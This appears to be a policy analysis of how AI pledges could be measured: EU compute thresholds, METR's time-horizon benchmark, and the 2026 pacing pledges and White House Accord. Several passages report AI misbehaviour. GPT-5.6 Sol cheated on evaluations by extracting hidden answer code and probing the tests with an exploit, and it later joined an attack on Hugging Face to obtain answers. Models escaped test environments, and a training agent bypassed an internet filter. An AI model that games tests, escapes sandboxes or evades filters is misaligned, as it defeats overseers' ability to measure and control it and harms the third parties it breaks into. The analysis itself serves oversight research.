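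*Distillation* is an easier way to stay below a compute threshold. A company trains a large "parent" model and then uses its output to train a smaller one. Suppose the parent took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the smaller model took 8 × 10^24, including the operations used to generate the parent's output. The smaller model is below the European threshold, no matter how much of the parent's ability it has acquired.

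The Commission may have narrowed this gap for companies that distil their own models. It treats later development by the same company as part of the original model's lifecycle, so the smaller model might have the same status as the original. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that the original model's compute need not count toward the smaller model's total, and a company with a borderline case could dispute its model's status.

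Under the Commission's working rule, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes responsible for the modified model when it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model in the example, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original counts as a systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations. A developer that keeps its compute secret may therefore lower the threshold at which its customers become legally responsible.

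The one-third limit looks too high given recent training methods. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rough example in which $2 million of further training makes a $20 million model perform like a $200 million one. Another company could download a model and train it further in this way for a tenth of the original cost, staying well below the limit. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit for now and described the rule as primarily forward-looking.

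A training compute threshold does not count the compute a model uses to answer questions, because that compute is used after deployment, even though more of it can make the same model more capable. No change to how training compute is counted would fix this, since whoever runs the model decides how much compute it can use for each answer.

Most of these choices are defensible individually. Excluding safety tests, for example, avoids penalising companies for testing more. Leaving out experiments is a bigger omission, because Epoch AI found from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. A limit on research compute would have to count experiments, which these rules exclude.

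### GPT-5 and the missing numbers

OpenAI used to make each numbered generation of GPT about 100 times as large as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of training compute to continue the trend. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, such as programming.

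Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, as on the training that followed. From about September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason made this later training much more productive. Epoch estimates that they allowed a developer to cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. Epoch stresses that this figure is rough, rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks. OpenAI apparently applied the techniques to a smaller model because it lacked the time to make them work on one as large as GPT-4.5.

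A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered the older, less useful one and missed its successor, GPT-5. GPT-5's relatively low compute was not very unusual. Epoch notes that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, so the models that used the most compute were often not the best.

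Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute again, because developers would soon exhaust the gains they could get from post-training with little compute. Outsiders cannot readily check this. The leading companies do not publish the training compute of their closed models, and there are no reliable public estimates for 2026 flagships such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Calculating compute by formula requires the numbers of parameters and training tokens, which are trade secrets, and estimating it from hardware requires knowing which chips were used to train which model.

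In Europe, a company must report its estimate of training compute to the Commission to two significant figures and explain how it calculated the estimate. The Commission has to keep trade secrets confidential, so competitors do not learn the number. A regulator can therefore check compute much better than a rival can. Two developers who wanted to hold each other to a compute limit would need an auditor or a regulator to tell them at least whether each had kept to it.

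### A voluntary code behind a legal line

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice relies partly on a compute threshold. EU law determines, largely by training compute, which providers must manage systemic risks, and only the code's safety and security chapter covers those duties. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model.

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories, plus xAI for one chapter. The 21 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. At least one small company, Accexible, was on the list in April but gone by August, with no reason given. The length of the list means little, because the Commission expects the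 safety chapter to matter only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code* quotes the company as saying it supported AI safety but found other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an "over-reach". TechInformed reported that no Chinese company had signed.

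Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu had both signed the Seoul commitments, which carry no penalty, but the risk of penalties doesn't fully explain which commitments companies sign. The EU code also asks for measures unrelated to catastrophic risk, and xAI accepted its safety chapter while rejecting the rest. A company that doesn't sign must still follow the law, and it loses the legal certainty that Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) says comes with signing.

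The code has kept its large signatories through its first 17 months, but for most of that time nobody could fine a company for breaking the underlying rules. Signatories agree to assess and reduce risks, which most already claimed to do. The code has never required them to stop training at a particular number of operations. That may also be why the dispute over the 10^25 threshold has been mostly about paperwork for European firms. If crossing it meant a six-month pause, companies would have far stronger reasons to distil, reclassify and choose low estimates of their compute.

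### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, test models itself, restrict or recall them, and fine companies. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), and the guidelines specify that the higher figure applies. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, amendments a week earlier had postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models, which are the part of the law that uses compute.

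The first formal questions went out within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. More than 30 other companies had to explain their training data and their handling of copyright. (Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the replies from the 30-odd companies, some of them Chinese, concerned safety.)

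After models escaped from test environments over the summer, the Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for every instance in which this had happened and for what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it can examine models directly, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. All the enforcement steps known by early December were requests for information.

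Still, nobody had these powers over the Seoul pledge, where Google could leave reporters' questions unanswered for months. The Commission can fine a company that gives it misleading answers, but its resources are modest. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models.

The EU AI Act may also have a gap in how it covers testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the Act's application to the attack on Hugging Face was unclear, because the Act generally exempts such testing. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, the duty to manage systemic risk applies from the start of the main training run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was already on sale, so the exemption may protect only the unreleased one. In either case, if both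 models were over the compute threshold, the threshold worked as intended, and the uncertainty is about what the law requires of models above it.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly concede that compute is a poor measure of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", further removed from harm than capability is. The paper recommends that regulators use compute as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and then apply capability and risk thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also describes initial filtering as a use of compute thresholds, and discusses alternatives, including effective compute and capability tests.

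The European law broadly lets a company whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations argue that the model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The company has to supply the evidence and meet the duties in the meantime. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it or has an equivalent impact.

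Using compute only as a filter answers the complaint that the threshold catches too many models. If it catches an unremarkable model, the developer has to do some analysis and exchange a few letters, and the mistake can be corrected. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that some models fall below the threshold. Their developers are not required to come forward, so the Commission must find the models itself, with a few dozen staff. A threshold used as a filter should therefore be set low and reviewed often, but the political pressure has been to raise it. The Commission's power to designate models will matter more each year that the threshold stays unchanged.

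The defence also does not apply to a promise to stop. If every leading developer agreed never to use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, their models would still improve, because a threefold yearly gain in efficiency has the same effect as a threefold increase in compute. If the largest runs would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, the cap would cut yearly growth in effective compute from 15-fold (3 × 5) to threefold, which is about 40% of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. If the best models' compute would have grown only about 1.5-fold a year, the fastest it could have grown between GPT-4 and GPT-5, developers would keep roughly 70% of the old pace. A cap on training compute could slow an AI race somewhat if someone trustworthy counted the operations, but it would have to fall every year to keep capability constant.

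## METR's time horizon as a measure of capability

Developers can still make their models more capable by other means under a cap on training compute, so a pledge could instead depend on what a finished model can do. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

### From timed experts to a number of hours

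METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete self-contained tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. For some tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the times of people who checked the task for faults.

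METR then has the model attempt each task six times. Software called a scaffold, or harness, gives the model tools and lets it work step by step. A computer scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose that factor is two, and a model has even odds on 16-hour tasks. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on eight-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on four-hour tasks. This model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four. These figures are similar to those reported for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR put its 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in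 AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as four hours. A pledge that mentioned only "a 16-hour horizon" would therefore be ambiguous, because it wouldn't specify the success rate.

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them, and models usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

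The shape of the curve is open to dispute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's curves also predicted results better than the standard method. Two evaluators with identical test results could thus report different horizons if they used different methods.

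### An outsider's number

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but the figures measure different things, and neither company can check the other's. METR gives every company's models the same tasks, publishes its analysis code and raw data, and does not sell models. A developer that suspects that a rival's figures are self-serving might well accept METR's instead.

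METR depends on those developers for access to unreleased models. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic edit the summary. METR used five other tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a budget. It said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

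According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic that autumn and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judging by scores on well-specified tests. That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold for "highly capable" models. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. Competitors therefore had to rely on METR's conclusion without seeing that evidence.

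A pledge based on the time horizon would need much less disclosure. METR could tell the signatories only whether a model was above the agreed number of hours, which would reveal few secrets. But METR would have to promise to test every relevant model, and it currently makes no such promise. In early September, its public chart had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### Hours of what kind of work?

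In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace human workers or endanger them. He criticises METR for timing a small and biased sample of people, and for using unrealistic tasks. A computer can score every task, none involves working with other agents, and few penalise mistakes. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work in these ways. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, since an employee who already knew the project would be faster.

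Companies' records of their own work suggest that the difference is large. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, so their 50% horizon on the company's internal work was probably no more than about three hours. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, released months earlier, had a horizon of at least 11 hours on METR's tasks, however METR scored it. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks, and nine minutes at Google. The corresponding estimates derived from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

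This matters less for a pledge than for a forecast. If the test exaggerated real ability by a constant factor, developers could agree on a higher threshold. But Naam argues that the gap between test results and real ability is growing, in which case a fixed number of hours would correspond to less and less useful work. The test may also be more realistic for some dangers than for others. Breaking into a computer system, for example, resembles METR's tasks in that the attacker can usually tell at once whether the attack has worked.

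### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The most serious dispute over a single time horizon measurement concerned GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would face. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

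METR's standard method treats such runs as failures, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. When METR discarded the runs, the figure rose to 71 hours, and when it counted them as successes, the figure exceeded 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

Each way of handling these runs has a drawback. Marking a run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut may have been able to do the work honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed, and the 95% confidence interval then stretched from 13 to 11,400 hours.

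Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months. At that rate, going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, so the treatment of cheating changed the estimate by as much as 18 months of progress would. METR concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

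Even when models didn't cheat, METR's tests had become too easy to measure the best ones well. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't to estimate the model's ability. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. If a model can do half of all such tasks, and either passes or fails each of the five, it has a 37.5% chance of passing at least four or at most one, which would make it look far better or far worse than it is. The shorter tasks also help determine the curve, but they can't make up for having so few long ones.

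Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, because the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's chart now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In March 2026, METR also fixed a mistake in its regularization, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely, and the readings of recent models fell by up to 20%. A 20% cut equals only about five weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time, so it hardly affects the long-term trend. But it could still lower a reading from 18 hours to 14.4, which would matter a good deal to a company with a threshold between them.

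### A pledge at 16 hours

Under a hypothetical pledge, every leading developer would add certain safeguards before any of its models exceeded a 50% time horizon of 16 hours on METR's test. The table applies this pledge to Claude Mythos Preview, whose 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each cell gives the measured horizon in hours and whether it would trigger the safeguards.

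| Figure used | Mythos Preview | Sol, cheating fails | Sol, cheating discarded | Sol, cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | At least 16: disputable | 11.3: no | 71: yes | Over 270: yes |
| Low end of interval | 8.5: no | 5: no | 13: no | Not reported |
| High end of interval | 55: yes | 40: yes | 11,400: yes | Over 270: yes |

With best estimates and METR's standard scoring, OpenAI would not need the safeguards. Anthropic probably would, though it could argue that "at least 16" does not establish that the model exceeded 16. OpenAI would benefit from avoiding a burden that its rival had to bear. To bind OpenAI too, Anthropic could reasonably demand that METR discard the cheating runs or count them as successes. OpenAI could just as reasonably reply that METR had always counted cheating as failure and should not change the rule for one model.

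The standard scoring also lets a model stay below the threshold by cheating more. Cheating lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon, even though it was a good reason to add safeguards. Within weeks of METR's evaluation, the model helped break into Hugging Face to find test answers.

If the pledge used the low end of METR's interval, neither company would have to act on any reading that METR gave an interval for. Both would save money, and the public would bear the extra risk. The companies would also benefit from imprecise measurement, because it pushes the low end down, so METR would have little chance of persuading them to pay for more long tasks.

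Using the high end of the interval reverses this incentive. Both models would need safeguards under all three treatments of cheating, so the companies would have nothing to gain by arguing about which treatment to use. A developer that thought the result unfair could help METR build better tests and narrow the interval. But the pledge would also cover weaker models. Claude Opus 4.6 would have needed the safeguards in February because its interval reached 66 hours, though its best estimate was only 12. The high end is still the best of the three choices if the safeguards are manageable, as Anthropic found its precautionary ones to be in 2025. If the pledge required a long pause, companies would probably not accept so many false alarms.

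Developers would also need to act early enough. A horizon test usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. If horizons double every four months, a company that needs two months to install its safeguards has to start when its best model reaches a horizon of about 11.3 hours. That is Sol's lowest reading, so even on the interpretation most favourable to OpenAI, the company would already have had to start installing them.

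### Rules to agree before anyone has a score

Developers can agree on rules most easily before they know whom the rules will favour, so the treatment of cheating by models is a clear candidate to settle early. Signatories could, for instance, keep METR's standard scoring but also have a high rate of cheating trigger the safeguards, so that a model could not avoid them by cheating.

They would also have to specify the scaffold. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation uses the lower score to compare companies. That is sensible for a ranking, but customers may use the model with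 the better scaffold, so a safety pledge should probably use the higher score. If a pledge with a threshold of 80% used the lower score, Astra would not reach the threshold, even though it can exceed it with the better scaffold.

Revisions need a rule too, because tests contain mistakes. Epoch AI's June 2026 update of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42% of them. Such errors should be corrected, but if a correction applies retrospectively, a company might remove safeguards from a model already in use, or find that it has been in breach for months. It would be simpler to apply each correction from the next model onwards and keep the existing model's safeguards in place until METR has retested it.

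Developers could also deliberately train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the leading models at the time, so a developer could noticeably lengthen its measured horizon by training on similar problems and solving one or two more. A developer whose pledge is tied to the metric might instead neglect those problems to keep its measured horizon short. To counter this, METR would need a larger supply of tasks that developers had never seen.

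Finally, the agreement needs a replacement ready before models saturate the test. METR introduced its current suite in January 2026 and considered it nearly saturated by its February progress report (METR, 2026). This is one argument for using perplexity, which OpenAI has proposed as a common limit, because perplexity does not depend on a fixed list of tasks.

On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that require judgement. In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist,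 welcomed the more creative tests. Such tests would be harder to use in a pledge, because people have to judge the results, and companies could dispute those judgements much as they dispute thresholds described in words.

Any new test would also need a new threshold, even if its results were still in hours. When METR moved to its current suite, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days (METR, 2026), but the horizons of individual models changed. GPT-5's went from 2 hours 17 minutes under the old suite to about three hours after the change and the March correction. Signatories could have METR run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, then set the new threshold at the level that corresponds to 16 hours on the old test.

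## The slowdown pledges and the White House Accord of 2026

Developers could use a shared measure such as METR's time horizon to decide together when to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in the second half of 2026, but each acted alone and on its own judgement. The joint promise that six companies made at the White House during the same months contains no measure and doesn't require anyone to slow down.

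### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

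The signatories thought these tools were necessary because companies and countries are "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This is the problem in the two-developer game described earlier.

The statement did not commit any companies, although some signatories run companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like developers to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

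AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs "above a specified capability level" are developed in a given jurisdiction. Pacing in this sense requires first choosing a capability level and a way to measure it. Nobody did this in the months that followed, so the slowdowns of 2026 were delays of particular projects rather than pacing as the paper defines it.

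### OpenAI's pauses

Gao's comment soon proved too pessimistic about short pauses. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed its broader development and paused work on its next model, Astra, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks and covered training that was preparing models for release. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

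OpenAI paused again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then suspended all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had just released. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

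OpenAI had not promised these pauses to its rivals or made them conditional on what its rivals did. It also had selfish reasons to stop, since a company whose agents break into other people's systems risks lawsuits and lost customers. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI would slow down to keep a shared pledge, but they show that a leading developer can stop important work for weeks during a race if it thinks the reason is good enough.

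### Amodei's three steps and the replies

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei was worried that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The attack on Hugging Face also worried him. He thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents, as poorly aligned as the ones in that attack, might be able to take over the entire internet.

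Amodei thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about today's risks. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Under his proposal companies would go on training models, but they would take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps:

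1. Every leading company gives *embedded evaluators*, who work for an outside organisation such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

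Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei considers this step the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

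The other two steps need a measure of progress, which Amodei doesn't supply. His model for a "speed limit" on self-improvement is SALT, the Cold War arms talks that led to caps on missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable". Embedded evaluators would partly meet the objection because they could see what the computers were doing, but only in countries that admitted them.

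The heads of three rival companies replied within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this does not endorse any specific policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Of the three, only Altman is reported to have promised anything, and his promise did not include slowing development.

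Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* saw the essay as an attempt to curb Chinese AI. This left the second and third steps without the government support they needed.

### A one-page accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

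The companies agreed to four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor models during training and use, particularly for hacking and biological or chemical threats. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second is an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator, and the fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the others.

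The Accord sets no score, amount of compute or other threshold at which a company must apply a control. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it includes no promise to withhold a model whose risks are too high. A company could train as fast as it liked without breaking the Accord. However, the Accord is firmer than the Seoul commitments about outside checks, because it does not leave them to each company's discretion.

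The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as the company intended, not whether they are good enough. If a company decided to review 1% of its agents' actions for signs of hacking, an auditor could truthfully report that this control works as intended, even though nobody reviews the other 99%. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have a broader job, including reporting incidents and assessing the alignment of models and training processes.

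Each company also picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method, so a clean report at one company might mean something quite different at another. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could use these meetings to choose a shared metric, but they have not promised to.

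There is no penalty for breaking the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to take them. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor, thought the Accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

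### The dates set in December

According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), the companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set dates for parts of the Accord.

| Part of the Accord | What is due | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | 31 December 2026 | How much monitoring is enough |
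| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 | Whether it can stop a project |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 | Who it is, what it may see and what it publishes |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 | What follows if it finds a breach |

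The Accord's deadlines make it easier to check. For example, a reporter can ask whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year and, if so, who the auditor is. But a company could meet every deadline with weak controls and a lenient auditor. The administration has also allowed some flexibility, because companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting on time.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer-protection agency, might be able to enforce such a pledge even though the pledge has no penalty. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC has used that law against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A developer that advertised its compliance with the Accord without hiring an auditor might face a similar case. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. This would be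 easier if the developer had no auditor than if its controls were not "robust", because nobody has defined that word. The FTC would also have to be willing to bring a case under a president who has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic went further than the Accord on 30 November, the same day that OpenAI proposed common limits based on perplexity. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*, he said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company had moved staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than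 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new advanced model for capabilities research, the work of making later models more capable. Amodei recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days and wants the law to require it of all leading developers. Unlike most of the thresholds discussed so far, this rule requires only counting days, not testing what a model can do.

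A wait delays the next model more when the new model is more useful. Suppose the new model would let researchers work *r* times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of *w* days, they keep using the old model and do the work that would have taken *w*/*r* days with the new one. The next model therefore arrives *w* − *w*/*r* days later than it would have without the wait. The last column of the table gives the largest number of generations possible in a year if each model needs its predecessor's help.

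| Wait | Delay if research would go 1.25 times as fast | Delay if twice as fast | Delay if ten times as fast | Most generations per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days | 13 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days | 54 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days | 81 days | 4 |

Anthropic's wait probably sets its research back by less than a week per model at present. Several generations of models contributed to the roughly twofold speed-up that METR estimated at the company, so a single new model presumably adds less. The rule will restrict the company more as models become more useful for research, which is when Amodei thinks a limit will matter most. Even so, 26 generations a year would be extremely fast, and a limit of four to six would do much more to prevent runaway acceleration.

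Counting days is also difficult. A company that updates a model every week must decide which updates count as a new model, and it could avoid the wait by calling a large improvement small. Labelling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" gave Google similar room for argument. Outsiders can't see when staff first use a model for research. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's records could check this, so the wait is a promising candidate for a shared rule if developers can agree on when it starts.

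### What one company's restraint shows

Global News attributes the gap between 14 days and 60–90 days to investor pressure. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier, raising a record $81 billion. But its shares were up about 10% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish it for the delay, though many other things can move a newly listed share's price.

The gap also fits the logic of the two-developer game, because a developer loses less by waiting when every other developer must wait too. Anthropic was prepared to wait 14 days by itself and to recommend a wait four to six times as long for everyone. This suggests that much of the restraint it favours depends on others holding back too, though a company risks little by recommending a law that looks unlikely to pass.

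Google released a new model, Gemini 4 Neon, in mid-November, about two weeks before Anthropic announced its delay. Companies train models well before they release them, so Google probably made the important decisions about Neon before it could have known about the delay. The release is not evidence that Google took advantage of Anthropic's restraint or neglected safety. The timing does show that Anthropic was willing to announce a delay soon after a rival had released a model. To find out whether such restraint spreads, outsiders would need to know whether Google postpones its next training run, and companies seldom publish those dates.

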